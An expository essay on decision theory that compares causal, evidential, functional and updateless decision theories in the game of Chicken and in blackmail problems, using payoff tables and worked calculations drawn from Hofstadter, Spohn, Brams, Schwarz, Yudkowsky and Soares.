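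Small doubts about the other player are less dangerous in Chicken than in some other games. Hofstadter describes a dilemma in which each of twenty people can push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A slight worry that someone might push is a reason to push, and everyone knows that the others have the same worry, so the doubt grows. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". In Chicken, a suspicion that Bob might go Straight gives Ann another reason to swerve, and the danger comes from her being confident that he will swerve whatever she does.

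### When copies should sometimes go Straight

Swerving is not always the best policy for copies. Suppose both swerving is worth 2 to each driver, winning is worth 6, swerving alone 1 and a crash 0. This is still Chicken, but the drivers would do better to take turns winning than to both swerve every time.

If copies can toss separate coins, they can share a policy of going Straight with probability p. Each then earns 2(1 − p)² + 7p(1 − p) on average, or 2 + 3p − 5p², which is highest when p is 0.3. The table compares this policy with the alternatives.

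| How the drivers choose | Chance each goes Straight | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always swerve | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Best common policy, separate coins | 30% | 9% | 2.45 |
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 80% | 64% | 1.2 |
| One shared coin decides who swerves | 50% | 0% | 3.5 |

Copies with separate coins should always swerve unless the average of the payoffs for winning and losing is higher than the payoff for a tie. In the usual table, that average is 2.5 and a tie is worth 3, so the copies should always swerve.

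Ann may be tempted to ignore her coin. If it lands on swerve and Bob follows his own coin, going Straight would earn her 4.2 and swerving only 1.7. Hofstadter considers the same temptation in a contest where twenty people may each claim a prize, paid only if exactly one claims it. The best common policy is to claim with a probability of one in twenty, and many people ask why they shouldn't claim anyway after a bad roll of the die. Hofstadter answers that anyone who would do so never really decided to follow the die. If Ann and Bob are copies, the reasoning that leads Ann to ignore her coin also leads Bob to ignore his, and they crash.

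A shared coin does better because with it one driver can swerve while the other goes straight, but this works only if something distinguishes the drivers, such as a rule that the northbound car goes straight on heads. Copies that have only identical private information cannot use the coin.

These calculations settle a dispute from a 2010 online discussion about timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a timeless agent as choosing as though it controlled the output of its computation wherever that computation runs. One participant said that two timeless agents who knew they were alike would swerve. Another replied that CDT does better in some versions of the game, because a mixed equilibrium beats symmetric cooperation.

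In the reply, only CDT agents may toss coins. If timeless agents may too, the symmetric equilibrium is one of the policies both players can follow, so an agent that chooses the best common policy can never do worse than that equilibrium. Even if timeless agents may not toss coins, the reply fails for any game with Chicken's order of payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium, Straight and Swerve are worth the same, and Swerve earns the value of a tie if the other player swerves and less if the other player goes straight. The equilibrium is therefore worth less than both players swerving.

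In other games, coins do matter. Tohmé and Viglizzo give an example in which two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copies that can't randomize get nothing, but if each flips its own coin, they get 1/2 each on average, the same as in the mixed equilibrium.

CDT drivers can still do better if they aren't quite alike. As the rounds of deliberation showed, a small known difference can lead one driver to choose Straight and the other to choose Swerve. In the game with a tie worth 2, they then average 3.5, compared with 2.45 for perfect copies. But timeless agents could also adopt a common policy that uses the difference, if both can see it.

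### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency Equilibria*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007), tried to build the link between the players' choices into game theory. Spohn starts with a probability for each outcome and lets the players' moves depend on each other in any way. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every move a player might make has the highest expected payoff, given what it indicates about the other player's move. If a move has no chance of occurring, Spohn gives it a tiny probability and works out its expected payoff as that probability shrinks to zero.

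Both drivers swerving is a dependency equilibrium in Chicken. Suppose that both swerve 99% of the time and play the mixed equilibrium the other 1%. A driver who goes Straight must be in the 1%, where the other driver is tossing a coin, so she expects 2, while a driver who swerves expects almost 3. Swerving stays better as the 1% shrinks towards zero. Spohn proves more generally that any pair of definite moves is a dependency equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. In his own version of Chicken, mutual yielding is worth 6 to each player, compared with 4.67 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium and 5.25, the most that both can get from a correlated equilibrium.

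But Spohn's concept does not require both drivers to swerve, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the two in which one driver wins. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria usually form a continuous family. The paper studies concepts in between, in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on one another.

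Spohn admits that dependency equilibria seem to be "causal nonsense", because Ann's and Bob's choices cannot each cause the other. He replies that two choices can be correlated without either causing the other if they have a common cause, and that the beliefs and desires behind Ann's and Bob's choices may have one. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the choices causally independent and lets only the players' beliefs be "entangled".

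Spohn thinks this improves on simply assuming that people in the same situation act alike, which is as compatible with mutual defection as with cooperation. Yet he also says players are free to break the entanglement. In Chicken, each driver is tempted to do so, since a driver who breaks it while the other keeps it gets 4.

### Duplicates and rational strangers

In *A puzzle for causal decision theory* (2008), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described a game in which two players get 2 each if they choose differently, 1 each if both choose the second option, and nothing if both choose the first. The players are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, and the universe is deterministic, so they are certain to choose alike. The second option therefore seems clearly better.

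Schwarz wanted to reach this conclusion with CDT but couldn't see how. Suppose both players choose the second option, and one asks what would have happened if she had chosen the first. A causal decision theorist imagines the smallest change that would have led her to choose it, perhaps a tiny miracle in her brain. That miracle needn't also happen in her duplicate's brain, so the duplicate would still have chosen the second option and she would have got 2. Schwarz asks whether this hypothetical outcome can justify a choice when she is certain that the two will never choose differently.

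Schwarz's follow-up, *Ah, sh, push it!*, turns to Reed Richter's game, in which two partners each choose between a safe and a risky act. This time he also considers a partner who may not be a duplicate but is known to be ideally rational. If rationality required the safe act, the partner would certainly choose it, and the risky act would then have the higher payoff. Schwarz notes that EDT gives the same result here.

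A similar argument works in Chicken. If rationality requires swerving, a rational Bob swerves, and Ann gets 4 by going Straight. If it requires going Straight, he does, and she does better to swerve. Her move would be irrational in both cases, but that gives her no reason to doubt that Bob is rational. This is a serious problem for Hofstadter's argument, which is about ideal reasoners rather than duplicates. Hofstadter assumes that there is only one rational answer, and that a player who reaches a different answer should expect the others to reach it too.

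Richter replied in the comments that if you and your clone had played 1,000 times and had always both chosen the safe act, you could be confident that you would both do so again. He argued that you would then have to give up simple CDT, which tells an agent with that confidence to take the risk. Schwarz agreed that this confidence conflicts with simple CDT, but kept CDT. He concluded that a causal decision theorist can't be both confident and reflective about what she will do in such a case.

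### Simulated populations

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tested how agents that recognize their own kind fare against others. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 7 points and mutual defection gave each 4, while an agent that defected against a cooperator got 10 and left the cooperator with 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Before each game, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. After every 100 games, high scorers were more likely to reproduce, low scorers were more likely to die, and a few agents changed type at random.

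FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified their opponent as another FDT agent, and otherwise defected. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they never cooperated and spread no faster than defectors. They began to take over at about 65% accuracy. When defectors heavily outnumbered them at the start, they took over only if random changes of type kept adding FDT agents.

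Topper ran two other games, a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes and a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess, but did not run Chicken. Topper also assumed that two FDT agents that received the same signal would always make the same move, which is the similarity that the argument from sameness depends on.

The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma need not carry over to Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an FDT agent loses little to a defector it recognizes, because it defects too. In Chicken, its best response to a stubborn driver, who always goes Straight, is to swerve. In a population of copies that swerve against each other and recognize every stubborn driver, the copies earn 3 per game, but the first stubborn driver to appear earns 4. If higher earners multiply, stubborn drivers spread until they make up half the population. By then they crash into each other so often that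 both types average 2.

### Sharing a theory is not enough

Two agents can both follow FDT without being copies. Besides a decision theory, a decision procedure needs prior beliefs, a description of the problem, and a way to break ties, and two FDT agents could differ in all of these.

Even real copies can crash if they don't know that they are copies. Suppose Ann and Bob run identical FDT programs, but each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other does, and that other drivers swerve 90% of the time. Straight then looks worth 3.42 and Swerve 2.81, so both go Straight. Like the two CDT drivers who each expected the other to swerve, they act on a false belief. (Updateless agents whose priors differ can deadlock for a further reason, which a later section explains.)

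Small differences in the problem cause trouble too. In the 2010 discussion, someone asked whether timeless agents would still cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if one player's payoffs were slightly higher. A defender of the theory said they would, as long as the change was too small to alter what a CDT agent would do. The questioner suspected the defender was making up the rule on the spot.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why such a rule is hard to supply. To evaluate Swerve, an FDT agent supposes that its decision function outputs Swerve for this problem. If the function in fact outputs Straight, that supposition is mathematically false, and by ordinary logic anything follows from it. Schwarz also asks whether the agent should hold fixed what the function outputs for a different problem. If two drivers' situations differ slightly, the answer determines whether Ann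 can infer anything about Bob's choice from her own. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. If so, there may be no fact about whether Ann and Bob run the same procedure. The objection is weaker for two machines that load the same file than for two people, or two programs by different authors.

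Yudkowsky and Soares hold that imperfect likeness weakens the dependence between two agents without removing it. That is plausible, but a driver in Chicken needs to know how much dependence remains, because Straight becomes the better move once it falls below a certain threshold. She may also have to judge it from evidence that the other driver controls, and he gets 4 if he passes for a copy and then goes Straight while she swerves.

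## What happens when one driver can predict the other?

Few drivers have an exact copy, but many have a record, a face or a source code that someone else can study. Suppose Bob can predict Ann in this way and she can't predict him. He forecasts her move and makes his best response to the forecast, so he swerves if he expects her to go Straight and goes Straight if he expects her to swerve. Ann knows that he does this. Let p be the probability that his forecast is right, whichever move she makes. Then:

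- Straight earns 4p + 0(1 − p), which is 4p.
- Swerve earns 1p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 − 2p.

Going Straight is better when p is above 1/2. An FDT driver therefore goes Straight against any predictor who does better than chance, because she treats the forecast as depending on her decision procedure's output. An EDT driver does the same, because going Straight is evidence that Bob has forecast it.

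Under both theories, Ann should swerve against a copy, but the same calculation also applies against a predictor. It uses r, the probability that both drivers make the same move. A predictor who makes his best response does the opposite of what Ann does with probability p, so r is 1 − p.

The table shows Ann's average payoff, including for a much worse crash.

| Accuracy of Bob's forecast | Ann swerves | Ann goes Straight, crash worth 0 | Ann goes Straight, crash worth −98 |
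|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | −47 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 | −21.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3.6 | −6.2 |
| 97% | 1.06 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 3.96 | 2.98 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With the worse crash, the threshold rises from 50% to about 97%. Ann should then go Straight only if Bob misreads her less than about once in 35 games.

A good track record, like similarity between drivers, may only reflect how popular one move is. Suppose most drivers swerve, and Bob forecasts Swerve 90% of the time whatever the other driver is going to do. Ann then gets 1.2 on average by swerving and 0.4 by going Straight. She needs to know how often Bob recognizes a driver who will go Straight. If Ann follows FDT, his forecast must also depend on her reasoning, not just on her family's gene for boldness.

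Ann can gain from Bob's forecast without sending him a message. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) calls interactions "acausal" when agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams studied the extreme case, a predictor who is never wrong. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), an ordinary person plays Chicken against a superior being who foresees her choice. She can reason that the being will make its best response to whatever she does, so it will go Straight if she swerves, but swerve if she goes Straight, to avoid a crash. She therefore goes Straight and gets her best outcome. Brams calls the being's disadvantage the paradox of omniscience.

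The paradox is rare. Of the 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties, Brams finds that only Chicken and five others let the ordinary player get her best outcome in this way at the being's expense. In these six games, the outcome is certain only because the being is omniscient and the other player knows it, since neither player has a move that is best whatever the other does and leads to that outcome. In two more games, the ordinary player can force her second-best outcome, which the being ranks lower than second. Both would prefer another outcome that the being's omniscience prevents.

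The payoffs depend heavily on the second condition, that the ordinary player knows about the other's omniscience. Suppose Ann doesn't know that Bob can foresee her moves, and tosses a fair coin as in the mixed equilibrium. Bob foresees how the coin will land and always does the opposite of what she does. They never crash, and each averages 2.5, compared with 2 if Bob couldn't predict her. If Ann then finds out, she goes Straight every time, and Bob's payoff falls to 1. He should therefore keep his ability secret, and if he can't, he would be better off losing it, as long as Ann knows he has lost it.

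The being loses only if it is also willing to give way when it foresees Straight. If it had thrown out its steering wheel before Ann chose, and she knew this, its foresight would not hurt it. The title of Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* is therefore too strong.

Brams's own solution is to let the players keep moving after their first choices. Applied to the usual table, the argument starts with both drivers swerving and getting 3 each. If Ann switches to Straight, she gets 4 and Bob gets 1. Bob can then switch to Straight too, which leaves both with 0. Ann prefers 1 to 0, so she goes back to Swerve, and Bob stays on Straight because he now gets 4. If Ann looks ahead, she sees that switching would leave her with 1, so she keeps swerving and gets 3. Bob reasons the same way.

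This works only if the players can reach the worst outcome and then leave it, as two states can when they mobilize their armies and later stand them down. Drivers who have crashed can't do this. Brams also describes a second paradox of omniscience, which affects six games, and further moves may not resolve it.

Foresight can be an advantage in other games. Brams calculates how accurately the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma must predict each other for cooperation to be stable, and suggests that the superpowers, with their reconnaissance satellites, could plausibly have predicted each other that well. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) discusses Brams's paradox alongside a paradox of altruism, in which players who each try to do their best for the others leave everyone worse off, a mistake an omniscient player would not make.

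### What causal decision theory advises the predicted driver

A CDT driver whom Bob can predict may also win, but CDT does not guarantee it. Bob makes his forecast before she chooses, so she treats it as fixed. If she thinks he has forecast Straight with probability s, she expects him to swerve with probability s. Straight is then worth 4s to her and Swerve is worth 1 + 2s, so Straight is better when s is above 1/2.

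If Bob is a perfect predictor, s equals Ann's own probability of going Straight. Both moves are then ratifiable, as an earlier section explained, so whichever one she settles on will look best to her once she has settled on it.

Under the rule that Harper took from Skyrms, an act gains probability in proportion to how well it does, and where Ann ends up depends on where she starts. If she starts with a 55% probability of going Straight, she reaches 78% after ten rounds of deliberation, goes on towards certainty and ends up with 4. If she starts at 45%, she falls to 2% after ten rounds and ends up with 1. The same rule pulled her back towards 50% when the other driver was an exact copy, but here it pushes her away from it. Harper's advice to pick the ratifiable act that looks best by her present beliefs does not help the Ann who starts at 45%, since Swerve looks better by those beliefs.

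An FDT driver's choice doesn't depend on her first inclination. She gets 4 if her procedure outputs Straight and 1 if it outputs Swerve, so she goes Straight. A causal decision theorist can reply that a CDT driver who is confident enough also gets 4, without supposing that she controls a past forecast. That is true, but CDT gives her no reason to be confident, so her confidence has to come from the right habit or upbringing.

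If Bob is slightly fallible and a crash is terrible, a CDT driver may not be able to stick with Straight even when she is confident that he will swerve. Suppose he predicts correctly 98% of the time and a crash is worth −98. By FDT's calculation, Straight is worth 1.96 and Swerve 1.04. But a CDT driver who has decided on Straight thinks there is a 98% chance that Bob is about to swerve. Given that, she values swerving at 2.96, because she would avoid the small risk of a crash and give up only the difference between winning and a tie. So she changes her mind, and Bob has probably foreseen that too. Only Swerve is ratifiable for her until his accuracy passes 99%.

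A CDT driver who knew that Bob was going to study her tomorrow would turn herself today into a driver who goes Straight. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines how a CDT agent would rewrite its own code. The agent gets one chance to change itself before it is copied. Each copy then gets another chance to change itself, and the two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. At the first chance, CDT recommends changing into an agent that cooperates with its copy, since both copies will inherit the change. At the second, CDT recommends no change, even though the agent's goals are the same, because neither copy can now affect the other.

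Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that starts with CDT and improves itself will not arrive at a satisfactory decision theory. The agent will prepare for predictions that people make after the improvement. But anyone who kept its original code can still use that code to predict the agent, which will treat those predictions as beyond its influence.

CDT agents would make such changes, and some people take this as a sign that successful agents will end up with "logical" decision theories, a family that includes FDT and UDT. Anthony DiGiovanni disputes this in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*. An agent may commit itself where the commitment causes others to predict it differently, but that doesn't show how it will act where there is no such effect. If agents that act on logical links do worse in those other cases, DiGiovanni expects selection to work against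 them. In Chicken, this means that a driver who has learned to look stubborn before Bob studies her won't necessarily go Straight when a forecast has already been made.

### When the stronger reasoner does worse

The driver with more foresight may also be smarter, so intelligence can be a handicap. In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a version of Newcomb's problem that shows this, now called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program and find out what is in box B. The predictor can't run the agent's program but can reason about the agent in general terms.

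The agent works out the contents of box B before it chooses. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor knows, without needing a simulation, that such an agent will calculate the contents and then take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the predictor's program might have taken one box and received the million.

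*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reproduces the trap with players that act on mathematical proofs. The agent can consult an oracle that settles questions no ordinary computer could, while the predictor reasons from stronger axioms. The predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty, and the agent then takes both. A commenter on a related model, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, suggests that the agent may be right to take both boxes if it can't trust the predictor's reasoning, since its own axioms can't establish that the predictor's are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would earn nothing but can't prove that it would earn the million.

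Slepnev also devised a game closer to Chicken, which Soares and Fallenstein retell. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

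Writing 9 can be the human's better choice even if she isn't certain that the agent will make its best response to her number. Suppose it will otherwise write 5. Writing 5 then earns her $5 either way, while writing 9 earns her $9 if the agent adapts and nothing if it doesn't. Writing 9 is better on average if the chance that the agent adapts is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that "increased predictive power can harm an agent". The agent loses because it can predict the human and she knows it will make the best response to whatever it predicts. If she knew that it always wrote 5, it would get $5, however well it could predict her. But if she believed that all agents that can predict her adapt, and would believe this whatever this one did, she would write 9 and both would get nothing. Refusing to adapt helps the agent only if her beliefs about it depend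 on what it would really do.

UDT chooses a policy before looking at any evidence, but this alone doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent in these games learns the other player's move by calculation rather than observation. Before calculating, it was uncertain only about what followed from facts it already had, which philosophers call logical uncertainty. An agent that sets aside its observations when it picks a policy, but uses every result it can calculate, will still simulate the human and write 1. To avoid this, it would have to choose a policy as if it had not done the simulation.

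### Logical time

Decision theorists who follow Abram Demski describe this pattern with an informal idea called logical time. One piece of reasoning is later than another in logical time if it depends on the other's result. For example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move is later in logical time than the imagined game because it depends on how that game turned out.

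A driver who tries to predict the other is trying to move second, in the sense that her choice responds to the other's. In many situations moving second is better, because the second mover has more information, but in Chicken the first mover has the advantage because the second adapts to her. For a driver to move first in this sense, the other driver must be reasoning about her.

Choosing early is neither necessary nor sufficient for moving first in the strategic sense. If Ann chooses at the last second, but by a rule so simple that Bob worked out the result a week ago, she has effectively moved first. If she instead sealed her choice in an envelope a month ago after tossing a coin that nobody else saw, she gains nothing from having chosen early, because Bob can't adapt to a choice he can't work out. A driver who throws out the steering wheel in full view both chooses early and shows the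 other driver her choice, which is why older discussions of commitment had little need to separate the two.

In Slepnev's number game, the human is earlier in logical time because she reasons only about what kind of agent she faces, while the agent reasons about her actual number. Simplicity is therefore an advantage, because other players can easily take a short, obvious decision rule as given. Thinking further is also risky, because a driver who works out what a stubborn opponent will do may find that her best response is to swerve.

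Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of logical time. In one partial model, a machine proves theorems in order of proof length, shortest first, and a theorem's logical time is when the machine proves it. But a predictor with stronger axioms may find a short proof about an agent whose own calculation is very long. The agent, which has weaker axioms, then wrongly treats the prediction as an earlier fact that it can't influence. Two players who predict each other would each have to be later than the other in logical time. A Nash equilibrium has a similar circularity, because each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In practice, a predictor that doesn't run the other's whole calculation has some chance of error, so the later party's actual choice still adds a little information.

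The idea also makes a one-off game look more like a repeated one. A player can learn from simpler versions of the same game, including versions in which both players had less time to think. If Bob learns about Ann from such cases, her way of playing them teaches him what to expect, and going Straight may teach him to swerve. But Bob's way of playing may be teaching her at the same time. (What happens when both drivers try to be the predicted one belongs to the later discussion of updateless agents.)

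### Responding to a driver who never yields

So far, Bob has always given way when he foresaw Straight, but it isn't obvious that he should. Now suppose Ann is the predictor, and everyone knows how she responds to what she foresees. If she always makes her best response, any driver can get 4 by committing unconditionally to Straight, and she gets 1 every time.

Ann could instead announce that she will match the other driver, going Straight if he goes Straight and swerving if he swerves. A driver who takes this policy into account will swerve, since swerving earns him 3 and going Straight earns him 0. But Ann will crash into drivers who go Straight whatever she does. If they are a fraction u of all drivers, matching earns her 3(1 − u) on average, which is more than 1 as long as u is below 2/3. If a crash is worth −98 instead of 0, matching earns her more than 1 only if u is below about 2%.

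Matching also makes Ann look like the drivers she is trying to discourage. If she yields to drivers who have committed unconditionally to going straight, others gain by committing too. If she refuses, she and the committed driver crash, and an observer who sees only those games can't tell her apart from a driver who never swerves. Unlike such a driver, she would have swerved if her opponent had, but her policy can influence him only if he knows this.

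Suppose Bob does know it and adopts the same policy. Each driver now intends to do whatever the other will do. Their policies allow both to swerve or both to go Straight, but don't determine which. If each waits to find out what the other will do, they may never decide.

Ann might try to yield only to obstacles and drivers that her policy could not have influenced. A fallen tree won't move whatever she does, and nobody put it there because they expected her to swerve, so she loses nothing by going round it. But a driver who threw out his steering wheel because he predicted that she would yield would have kept it if she were the kind of driver who refuses, so under FDT she should treat him differently from the tree. To do this, she has to work out why the other driver won't swerve, and a driver who committed in order to exploit her has good reason to pretend that he would have gone Straight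 anyway.

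## Should an agent give in to threats?

A driver who throws out his steering wheel because he expects the other driver to yield has made a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives another example, in which Ann and Bob each own $10,000. Bob has a button that would destroy all of Ann's money, though pressing it would cost him $500. He threatens to press it unless she sends him $1,000.

Bob first decides whether to make the threat and how much to demand. Ann then pays or refuses. If she refuses, Bob either presses the button or backs down.

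| What happens | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Ann pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Ann refuses and Bob backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Ann refuses and Bob presses the button | −$10,000 | −$500 |

Like the union that threatens to strike, Bob will back down if he cares only about this money and is free to choose at the end. Ann should therefore estimate the chance, q, that he would press the button anyway. Refusing costs her $10,000 × q on average, so paying is better for her when q is above 10%.

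Bob can raise q by connecting the button to a timer that only her payment will stop, or by first destroying a little of her money to show that he means it. He may also want a reputation for ruthlessness, which would give him a reason to press the button after she refuses. But a reputation for extortion can drive away people who would otherwise trade with him. A threat is also harder to make believable if Bob could carry it out only long after the dispute.

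If Bob makes a binding threat, he gains $1,000 if Ann pays and loses $500 if she refuses, so the threat is worth making if the chance that she pays is above one third. Ann can raise his potential loss with a button of her own. Suppose pressing it would cost Bob $2,000 and Ann $1,000, and she is certain to press it if he presses his. A refusal would then cost Bob $2,500, so the chance that she pays would have to be above about 71%. But a refusal would also cost Ann $11,000 instead of $10,000, and her button deters Bob only if he believes she would press it.

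### Why a CDT agent pays

Suppose the timer is running. If Ann follows CDT, she compares losing $1,000 with losing $10,000, and pays. She also pays if she follows EDT, because she already knows about the timer, and refusing would be evidence of a much larger loss. Anyone who knows she follows either theory can expect to collect. Carrying out the threat would cost Bob $500, but he never has to do it because Ann pays.

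A CDT agent does consider what paying will cause later. If other people will hear that Ann paid, they may make demands too. Refusing is better for her if paying would lead to more than nine further demands of the same size and refusing would lead to none. This is one reason for a government to announce, as the United States does, that it never pays ransoms. After the announcement, the government would also lose credibility by paying. But if nobody will find out that Ann paid, or she will never face another threat, CDT gives her no such reason to refuse.

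Ann would do better if, before Bob set the timer, she had committed to refusing and he had known it. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, CDT and EDT agents would pay to make such a commitment. FDT and UDT agents refuse even if they have not made one.

### What a refusal is supposed to prevent

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusal with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that, once running, will publish the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself after it starts. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects payment. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

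CDT and EDT agents pay, but an FDT agent refuses. She considers what would follow from each output her decision procedure could give in response to such a letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer will have predicted that and not started the program, and she loses nothing.

Her refusal is supposed to prevent the blackmailer from starting the program. Once the program is running, refusing ensures publication. The argument therefore depends on a link between her refusal and the blackmailer's earlier decision, through the blackmailer's prediction. If the blackmailer would have started the program whatever the prediction, refusing prevents nothing, and an FDT agent who knows this pays.

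UDT gives the same answer by comparing policies. In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly has written a virus that would cost both him and the system at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Before any virus appears, the policy "never pay" is clearly better than "always pay", and a UDT agent still follows it afterward.

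Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing between policies. One available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation, and the agent can still choose it when that is wise. An agent that always decides after looking can't choose any other policy. They also say that the agent that refuses acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction.

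A CDT agent could also refuse if it committed in advance, but not once the threatener has its original code, because the agent treats predictions made from that code as beyond its influence. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a variant called Retro Blackmail, where the researcher has the code before the system gets a chance to rewrite itself. If a CDT agent is sure that the virus is coming, it expects to lose $150 million if it becomes an agent that refuses, instead of $100 million if it doesn't, so it would pay $49 million to avoid the change. To solve this problem, an agent that compares policies must treat the prediction as logically dependent on its own reasoning, as well as considering each policy's causal effects.

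### A letter that is only evidence

Another problem in these papers resembles blackmail but contains no threat. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, calls it XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule.

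If she follows EDT, she pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying means that the house is sound and refusing means that it has termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because neither the payment nor the procedure that leads to it has any effect on termites. An FDT agent accepts that her policy affects when the letter comes, but the letter itself does no damage. If she is disposed to pay, she gets it only when the house is sound, and if she is disposed to refuse, only when it has termites.

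This mistake can be expensive. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, an AI system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. A system that pays receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100.2 million on average, including the losses from scandals. A system that refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

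XOR Blackmail is thus an argument against EDT, but it doesn't support refusing a real threat, because the sender never offers to cause or prevent any harm. Even a CDT agent that would pay in Mechanical Blackmail refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail, so refusing requires no special theory.

### How many threateners must respond to the policy?

Real blackmailers make mistakes, and some don't try to predict their victims at all. Returning to Ann and Bob, let us count in hundreds of dollars, so that paying costs Ann 10 and execution costs her 100. Consider everyone who would threaten her if she had a policy of paying. Suppose a share s of them would threaten her whatever her policy was, and would carry out the threat if she refused. The rest threaten only people who pay. For each of these potential threateners:

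- A policy of paying costs her 10, because all of them threaten her.
- A policy of refusing costs her 100s on average, because only the share s threaten her, and they all carry it out.

Refusing is better when s is below 10%. If she refuses, she loses 5 on average when s is 5%, and 20 when it is 20%. The share s includes people who misread her or can't read her, people who enjoy doing harm, and people who bound themselves before they learned what she was like. If some of them are bluffing, she loses less by refusing than these figures show.

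In general, the threshold is what the agent loses by paying divided by what it loses if the threat is carried out. The same rule gives the limits found earlier for a driver in Chicken who matches the other's move. The table applies this rule to the blackmail problems.

| Case | Cost of giving in | Cost of execution | Refusing is better if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 10 | 100 | 10% |
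| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 67% |

Yudkowsky and Soares do the same calculation for a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. (The paper's own example of a rate at which she pays is 0.011%, evidently a slip for 0.11%.)

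FDT is therefore not a rule against ever giving in. A small demand backed by an enormous harm is the hardest kind to refuse, because even a few threateners who ignore the victim's policy make refusal too expensive. (Yielding only some of the time is another possibility, which belongs to the later discussion of fairness.)

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

If Ann has a policy of refusing and a threat arrives anyway, she knows it came from someone her policy did not deter. She now loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay in such a case. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, this person should refuse, because people who refuse rarely meet blackmailers. Schwarz answers that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible,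 so an FDT agent can end up in this position. He also assumes that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing has no value as a signal.

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one in a million such blackmailers would ignore her policy, so she would pay any ordinary blackmailer. But Schwarz can legitimately assume a blackmailer that reliable, and in that case FDT does recommend ruin over the loss of $1.

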